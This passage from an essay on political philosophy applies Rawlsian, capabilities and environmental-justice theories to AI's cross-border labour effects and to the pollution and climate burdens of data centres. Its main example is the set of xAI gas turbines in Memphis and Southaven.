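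A third difficulty is that access to AI competes with other claims. Clean water and primary schools are also conditions of basic capabilities, and a village that lacks either has better uses for its money than AI accounts. Even in rich countries, the case for access is stronger when a public service or an employer has made AI necessary, because a person without it is then shut out of something she was already entitled to. If AI is only an advantage, a Rawlsian would judge access like any other part of income and opportunity, and a sufficientarian might see no claim at all.

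### Across borders

A theory of justice for a single society is hard to apply to a call-centre agent in Manila who loses her job because an American bank has bought a chatbot. Her country's institutions didn't make the decision, and she can't vote in the country where the bank made it.

Rawls extended his theory to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), but he did not apply the difference principle between countries. He thought well-off peoples have a duty to assist "burdened societies", whose history and circumstances prevent them from running just or decent institutions. The duty ends once they can. He illustrated the cut-off with two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it unacceptable to tax the first country to benefit the second,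 since each had made its own choice.

The Philippines has working institutions, so the agent could probably claim nothing under this duty. But Rawls also required that trade between peoples be fair, and that cooperative arrangements be corrected if they had unjustified effects on how peoples share benefits. If American banks gained from AI trained on recordings of Filipino agents' calls without paying for them, a Rawlsian could object on those grounds without appealing to a global difference principle.

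The political theorist Charles Beitz had already argued, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), that Rawls's own reasoning leads to such a principle. He argued that countries trade, lend and invest so much that the world economy resembles the basic structure of a single society, and that nobody deserves to be born in a country rich in natural resources any more than to be born into a rich family. Pogge, the defender of resourcism, argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the governments of rich countries have shaped the rules of trade, lending and property in ways that predictably keep people poor. On his view, they are violating a duty not to harm, which is harder to dismiss than a duty to be generous.

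AI makes Beitz's description more plausible. A single chatbot may depend on minerals from one continent, chips from another and data workers on a third, and its owners can replace workers in a country where they have no office. Rawls's example of the two countries also fits badly, because the agent's country chose to train its young people for an industry that foreign firms are now automating, rather than choosing a pastoral life. Defenders of Rawls reply that no global authority can tax, legislate and enforce as a state does, and that the difference principle is a rule for designing institutions that do. This explains why nobody can apply the principle worldwide at present, but it is a weaker reason for thinking that the resulting inequalities are just.

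In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum gives humanity as a whole the duty to secure the ten capabilities for everyone, which avoids the dispute over whether the world is one society. Humanity then has to assign that duty to institutions. She relies on national governments, but also asks rich countries to transfer a substantial part of their income to poorer ones and multinational companies to promote capabilities where they operate. On this view, the agent in Manila has a claim if unemployment takes her below the threshold for any of the capabilities, but not merely because an American doing the same job earned ten times as much. Beitz would start from that pay gap.

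The United Nations Development Programme examined AI in its *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled *A Matter of Choice*. The report found that the gap in human development between the richest and poorest groups of countries had widened for four years in a row. About half of the respondents to its international survey thought AI could automate their jobs, yet six in ten expected it to create new opportunities for them. The report recommended building an economy in which AI complements people instead of competing with them, directing innovation towards that end, and investing in education and health. These are aims for national policy, but the companies that decide what to build limit how far a poor country can pursue them.

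### Who owes what?

O'Neill's criticism of rights without duties applies to a right to work, training or access to AI. Everyone has a duty not to torture others, but nobody in particular has failed a person who lacks these things until an institution has made someone responsible for providing them. O'Neill thought that proclaiming such rights without assigning the duties can be a bitter mockery to the people who need them most. She also argued that states aren't the only agents of justice. Where a state is too weak to act, a company or charity with the power to help may have duties that it wouldn't have elsewhere.

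On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, without a vote. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution lists decent labour standards, non-discrimination and privacy among the interests that AI may harm, and mentions digital divides within and between countries. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to act against AI's negative effects. It also recommends that states and companies carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find out whom a system may harm and to deal with the harm.

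La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news report, adds that a human must control any decision involving AI, that states should establish who is responsible, and that developing countries must be able to join discussions of regulation. The resolution also encourages digital public goods, including access to digital infrastructure, which comes close to Buccella's claim. Council resolutions don't legally bind states. Shany welcomes this resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

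The resolution draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses, companies must respect rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by a group of experts, explains how the principles apply to organisations that buy and use AI as well as those that develop it. The invented city therefore couldn't leave the matter to its supplier. It would have to ask before signing the contract who might be unable to claim, and offer a remedy to anyone the assistant wrongly refused.

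This division of duties works best for harms with an identifiable victim. It helps the ten trainees whom the city never hired much less, because no applicant can show that she would have got one of the jobs, and an employer who stops recruiting has not violated anyone's rights in the ordinary sense. Their claim is against the national government, which can change the number of first jobs through its powers over taxes, education and public employment. The agent in Manila also has a government, but a different government collects the tax on the bank's larger profits.

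## How do the standards judge AI's environmental burdens?

The invented city's benefits assistant runs on computers that need electricity and cooling. People who live near those computers, or near the power plant that supplies them, may be in another state and have no use for the assistant.

The assistant's share of the burden is tiny. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. If each of the ten thousand claimants sent a hundred such messages a year, they would use 240 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in eight days. But the total for all users is large. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres, which also do much besides AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and projects about 1,000 by 2030. Testing one product would miss this total, so the standards have to be applied to the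 rules on siting, power and pollution that cover all data centres.

### Who bears the costs

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so its effects don't depend on where a data centre is. Other burdens fall on particular people. Utilities usually charge all their customers for new plants and power lines. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, a grid that serves 13 American states, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's payments for keeping enough power plants available. Utilities pass such payments on to households. An extra $20 a month is 0.6% of a family income of $37,500, but only 0.1% of a family income of $200,000.

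Many data centres also evaporate water for cooling, which matters most to people who share a limited supply. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed considered water. Only 1% of the well-being studies examined the social effects of computing itself, such as the burden on people who live near data centres.

Air pollution from power plants shortens lives. Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI* describes a December 2024 forecast that by 2030, air pollution from AI could cause up to 1,300 premature deaths and nearly $20 billion in health costs a year in the United States. The actual figures will depend on how companies power their data centres.

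Totals like these can also point to the wrong priority. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Michael Cork estimates that gas turbines at a data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. His estimate for a plant near Memphis is $30 million to $44 million, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The Virginia figure is higher largely because more people live nearby. But Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the country, whereas Cork expects the Memphis plant to do most harm to people with low incomes and high rates of asthma. Minimising total damage would therefore mean starting with Virginia, but a prioritarian might start with Memphis.

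### A power plant on a state line

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI (part of SpaceX since early 2026) began building data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, for its chatbot Grok. The grid couldn't deliver enough power on xAI's schedule, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines.

The first data centre, Colossus 1, is in southwest Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. According to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, up to 35 turbines ran there without permits or pollution controls. The mayor, in a message from the City of Memphis, put the number at 21 and said federal rules allowed them as temporary power. The Tri-State Defender reported that the county approved 15 turbines with equipment to limit nitrogen oxides in July 2025.

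Colossus 2 is in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators held that portable turbines could run there for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that they had counted 69 turbines by July 2026, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. The civil rights organisation NAACP had already sued xAI over the first 27. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that these could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, when the law requires a permit at 250. In October a federal judge refused the US government's request to dismiss the case, but *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) notes that the court has not decided whether the company broke the law. Meanwhile, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for the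 site.

Cork's study of those 41 turbines found that fine-particle pollution could rise by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some neighbourhoods. The Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports that this corresponds to about three more deaths per 100,000 people a year, and that exposure would be highest in South Memphis neighbourhoods where residents are disproportionately Black and already have high rates of chronic illness. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which supports the lawsuit, commissioned the study. State regulators say the plant can meet all air-quality standards. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are* reports that a University of Memphis professor also modelled the company's turbines and found no threat to local air if the company's figures are accurate. Both studies relied on models, and neither measured anyone's health.

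The benefits are easier to count. The mayor expected the company to pay $12 million in tax to the city and $14 million to the county in the first year, with no subsidies. A city ordinance reserves a quarter of the city's share of the property tax for neighbourhoods within five miles. This year's sum is about $3.26 million, all of it for the area around Colossus 1, where the Tri-State Defender reports 11,000 homes and a median family income of around $37,500. The sum comes to just under $300 per home. *SpaceXAI has become a major force for good in Memphis* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposts a supporter's claim of almost 3,000 local jobs, which is not an official count.

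### Is clean air a primary good?

Rawls's list of primary goods includes neither clean air nor a stable climate. In *A Theory of Justice* he classed health as a natural good, which institutions influence but don't directly control. This describes Southaven poorly, because a state board there decides how many turbines may run near people's homes and schools.

Income can't stand in for clean air, because a family can buy an air purifier but not better air for its street. Rawls allowed for this in *Justice as Fairness*, where he wrote that an index of primary goods could, if necessary, include public goods such as clean air and unpolluted water. The political theorist Derek Bell argued in *Environmental Justice and Rawls' Difference Principle* (2004) that Rawls's theory can be extended to environmental burdens. On his view, the concentration of hazards in poor and minority neighbourhoods shows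 that democracies are failing to live up to liberal principles, not that the principles are at fault.

If clean air is added to the index, more income could make up for dirtier air, because the index combines its contents into a single measure. Norman Daniels's argument that fair opportunity requires protecting health avoids this problem. A child who misses school because of asthma loses some of the chances that equally talented children have, and Rawls wouldn't let extra income for the poor make up for that. The argument supports strong protection for children and workers, but weaker protection for a retired person whose breathing gets worse. For her, a Rawlsian would have to rely on the principle that a society must meet basic needs first.

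### What later generations can claim

Climate change will mostly harm people who aren't yet born. Rawls thought the difference principle couldn't apply between generations, because later people can do nothing to improve the lives of earlier ones. He instead proposed a just savings principle, which requires each generation to pass on enough for just institutions to exist and last. These savings include knowledge and machinery as well as money. Once just institutions are secure, a generation need not add more. The savings principle also limits the difference principle, so a society may not raise the incomes of its poorest by using up what its successors need.

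Rawls had trouble explaining why people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to save for later generations. They know that they all belong to one generation, though not which one, and their decision cannot change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls first assumed that they cared about their children and grandchildren, which would do little to protect people living several centuries later. He later asked which principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

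Forty-one turbines at the Southaven plant, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, would generate about 10.5 terawatt-hours if they ran at full power for a year. At roughly half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about five million tonnes. Someone born in 2090 might be glad the plant ran if the AI led to cheap clean energy, but would have little reason to be if the only benefit was that people in 2026 got a better chatbot a year earlier.

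The just savings principle doesn't specify which losses later people can be expected to accept in exchange for which gains. If savings are counted as a single total, a generation could leave behind a hotter planet and better computers and still have saved enough. A country might also keep just institutions in a badly damaged climate, in which case the principle would give little reason to object to the damage.

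Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is a further difficulty. Large policies change who is born, because they affect who meets and when couples have children. A woman born in 2200 may exist only because of our energy policy, so she can't easily claim that it made her worse off. Rawls's principle handles this problem fairly well, because it concerns what a generation owes to whoever comes next and doesn't require an identifiable victim.

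Other philosophers have proposed ways to divide natural resources directly. Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, argues that everyone, including future people, is entitled to an equitable share of the benefits of the world's resources, and thinks both Rawlsians and libertarians should agree. Smolenski (2012), in *The Climatic Difference Principle*, applies a version of Rawls's difference principle to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, as an alternative to giving everyone an equal allowance. These proposals address the climate more directly than the savings principle does, but they require a global authority that doesn't exist.

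### Floors and ceilings

Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes living in relation to nature. The American political theorist Breena Holland thinks this understates the environment's role. Nobody can stay healthy, raise children or earn a living without air to breathe and water to drink, so she treats a sustaining environment as a precondition of all the other capabilities.

In *Ecology and the Limits of Justice*, Holland (2008) concludes that Nussbaum's theory needs capability ceilings as well as thresholds. A ceiling limits what some people can do when doing it would push others below a threshold. Her example is a 1993 cholera outbreak caused by damage to aquatic ecosystems. She argues that such damage gives some people advantages in wealth and power and makes it harder for others to get ahead. In Southaven, a ceiling might limit the company's freedom to generate its own power without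 pollution controls, even if its customers wanted the service.

Ceilings on consumption restrict freedom, so a theory built on freedom has to justify them. Nussbaum has criticised limits on material consumption as paternalistic, because they prescribe one idea of a good life. *The capabilities approach and environmental sustainability* (2015) replies that she overlooked that justice can require limits. Like requiring drivers to stop at a red light, requiring people to consume less so that others can breathe doesn't tell them how to live well.

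That paper nevertheless finds shortcomings in ceilings and proposes limiting functionings instead. Each person would have a budget consisting of a fair share of environmental resources and could choose any combination of functionings within it. Suppose the budget is 100 units, a long flight uses 60 and heating a large house uses 50. A person could do either, but not both. This leaves more choice than a ban, and it limits the activities that cause the damage, since having the opportunity to fly causes no pollution unless someone flies.

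A personal budget doesn't work well for a data centre, though. Someone would have to divide the emissions from Southaven among Grok's users, the company's shareholders and perhaps the Pentagon, which is also a customer. A budget also wouldn't protect the neighbours, because a million users could each stay within theirs while all the exhaust came out in one place. Holland's ceiling is better suited to local pollution, and the budget to carbon dioxide.

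### What a community loses

Pollution had changed people's lives before any court or doctor established that it had made them ill. According to the NAACP's complaint, a couple who live about five and a half miles from the turbines have spent less time outdoors and invited relatives less often since they learned of them, and a nurse who lives within a mile wears earplugs at night. These are allegations, but they describe losses of play, affiliation and the use of one's own garden, which a count of deaths and hospital visits leaves out.

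The political theorist David Schlosberg argued in *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007) that environmental movements want a fair distribution of hazards, but also recognition, a say in decisions, and protection for communities as well as individuals. In a later paper, he and David Carruthers discussed Native American tribes that opposed a ski resort's plan to make snow from treated sewage on mountains they consider sacred. Even if the snow made nobody ill, it would damage a communal religious practice.

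Residents of Southaven had little say over the first turbines because the state required no permit, and so no public consultation. A February 2026 hearing on the permanent turbines drew hundreds of people and unanimous opposition, but regulators approved the turbines the next month. Angie Davis, whose daughter and granddaughter live next to the site, doubted that it would have happened there "if the powers that be thought we could fight back", a complaint that would stand even if the air turned out to be safe.

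But taking part doesn't guarantee agreement. In Memphis, home repairs were the top priority in a study with 250 participants, three-quarters of them from the affected communities, and the city gave repairs the largest share of the money. In September 2026, residents at a public meeting rejected the plan and demanded spending on healthcare, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southwest Memphis residents balk at city officials' $3.2 million SpaceXAI tax fund*. The study's participants and the people at the meeting may have been different groups, and the idea of a community's capability doesn't determine which group spoke for the community.

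### Other species

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that animals have claims of their own, apart from the value that people get from living alongside them. Every sentient creature, she says, should have the chance to live the life characteristic of its species, and people wrong it when they block this through cruelty or neglect. She doesn't extend claims of justice to plants or ecosystems, which matter because of the creatures that depend on them.

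Nussbaum praises a 2016 American court ruling against the government's approval of a naval sonar system. The judges took seriously that the noise disrupted whales' normal behaviour, even where it caused no physical injury. A constant drone from turbines might similarly prevent birds from hearing one another's calls, but estimates of health damage at Southaven cover only humans. Rawls's theory has little to offer here, because he thought that cruelty to animals was wrong but that duties of compassion towards them fall outside a theory of justice.

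Almost any source of power harms some animals. Wind turbines would spare the people of Southaven and the climate, but they kill birds and bats. Nussbaum advises looking for arrangements that remove such conflicts. For instance, operators can stop the blades on calm nights when bats are migrating. Such arrangements won't always be possible, and she offers no formula for weighing a bat's life against a child's asthma.

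### Can money make the burden just?

The difference principle could allow the arrangement if the people near the turbines are among the least advantaged and the tax money makes them better off overall, on an index that includes clean air, than they would be without the data centres. The mayor made a similar case, pointing out that mould and lead paint in people's homes also harm their children and that the tax would pay for repairs.

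The actual arrangement still looks unlikely to satisfy the difference principle, which requires the greatest feasible benefit to the least advantaged. The company could have waited for grid power or fitted pollution controls from the start. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would bring in at least $10 billion a year, about 3,000 times this year's neighbourhood fund. These figures are revenues, not profits, but they suggest that the company could have offered more.

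The company could reply that it would have built elsewhere if Memphis had insisted on a delay. G. A. Cohen's objection to high pay for the talented applies here too, since the better alternative would be unavailable only because the company refused it. Cities can do little about this individually, but a national rule on pollution controls would remove most of the threat to build elsewhere.

The money also doesn't reach everyone who lives near the pollution. Taylor Logsdon lives near the plant in Southaven, outside the area that this year's fund covers. Gaffney reports that her husband makes $21 an hour landscaping, they pay roughly $500 a month on their house, and she doubts they have the money to move. Inside the area, Haslam (2026), in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*, reports that the first $2 million will go to home repairs. Hackett (2026), in *City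 Uses Data Center Tax Revenue to Assist Memphians with Home Repair*, puts the maximum loan at $25,000, so the money would cover only 80 full loans. Under the plan the mayor presented in July, the city would forgive a loan after five years if the owner stayed in the home. The loans would help people who want to stay, but not those who want to move away from the pollution.

Tenants may be worse off than owners. The Daily Memphian's *Data centers had little impact on Memphis home prices, assessor reports* describes a county study that found no effect on home values or rents. Owners can therefore still sell at the usual price, while a tenant whose air has got worse still pays the same rent.

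The best objection to compensation is that it makes poverty a reason to pollute poor neighbourhoods, because people who need money badly will accept a risk for less of it. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that used this reasoning to conclude that poor countries should take more of the world's toxic waste. He later said the memo was ironic. A difference principle that trades clean air against income could permit the same pattern within one country if the payments were large enough. To avoid this, a Rawlsian has to put health under fair opportunity or basic needs, where extra income can't outweigh it.

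Nussbaum's theory doesn't allow the exchange if it takes anyone below the threshold for bodily health, because she rules out trading one central capability against another. Krystal Polk, who has asthma, is a clear example, since a grant for somebody else's roof doesn't help her. According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, she felt forced to empty her family's home and cancel her plans to retire there after turbines began running across the street.

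The threshold view is harder to apply to everyone else. Three extra deaths a year per 100,000 people raise each resident's annual risk of dying by about 1 in 33,000. If that is enough to push someone below the threshold, then roads and bus depots may violate it too. If it isn't, the theory could permit a plant that kills one person a year in a district of 33,000, as long as nobody knows in advance who it will be. One solution is to set the limit by what is safe for a child with asthma rather than for the average resident. This protects the people most at risk, but regulators still have to decide how small a risk is acceptable, without guidance from Nussbaum's list.

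The ban on trade-offs may also permit more compensation than it seems to. Removing mould from a bedroom protects the same capability as cleaner air outside, so a family that gets both the turbines and the repair might breathe better air overall. However, this would justify the burden only for families who get the repair, and the city's July plan set aside just $20,000 for distributing cooling devices. Holland's later work, as the bookseller NHBS describes it, treats environmental goods as comparable but not commensurable, so an official could compare the plant's effects on two people's health without putting a price on either. Cork's $44 million helps show that the damage is large, but on her view paying it wouldn't give the company the right to cause that damage.

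### Climate benefits for many, exhaust for a few

AI might prevent far more environmental harm than it causes, for example by improving power grids or speeding up research on clean energy. Of the environmental studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 82% expected mainly positive effects, but most looked at particular applications, often tools designed to help the environment. Among the 11% that examined wider effects, such as people using more of something once it becomes cheaper, only 53% were positive. Grok is a general chatbot, so evidence about smart grids is a poor guide to what the turbines in Southaven will achieve.

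Suppose, though, that a data centre has a 1% chance of leading to a discovery that saves 1,000 lives a year, and that its turbines will kill two people a year. Someone who adds up lives would build it, since it would save an expected ten lives a year, but someone who thinks each neighbour has a claim to a threshold level of health would refuse, because the people who die gain nothing from the lives saved elsewhere.

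The two views conflict less if the company can also wait a year for clean power. Over ten years of operation, waiting would save 20 neighbours but lose ten expected lives, so even someone who adds up lives should wait. If the chance of the discovery were 5%, a year's delay would lose 50 expected lives, and the two views would conflict again.

The strongest argument against waiting is that victims of climate change are among the worst-off people in the world. A farmer whose land is turning to desert could ask why a small risk to people in Tennessee should outweigh her need. Someone defending the plant's neighbours can reply, as Thomas Pogge does about poverty, that a duty not to harm people is stricter than a duty to help them. The company would cause the deaths near its plant but only fail to prevent those elsewhere. But the turbines' carbon dioxide harms the farmer too, so the company can't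 treat her only as someone it might help.
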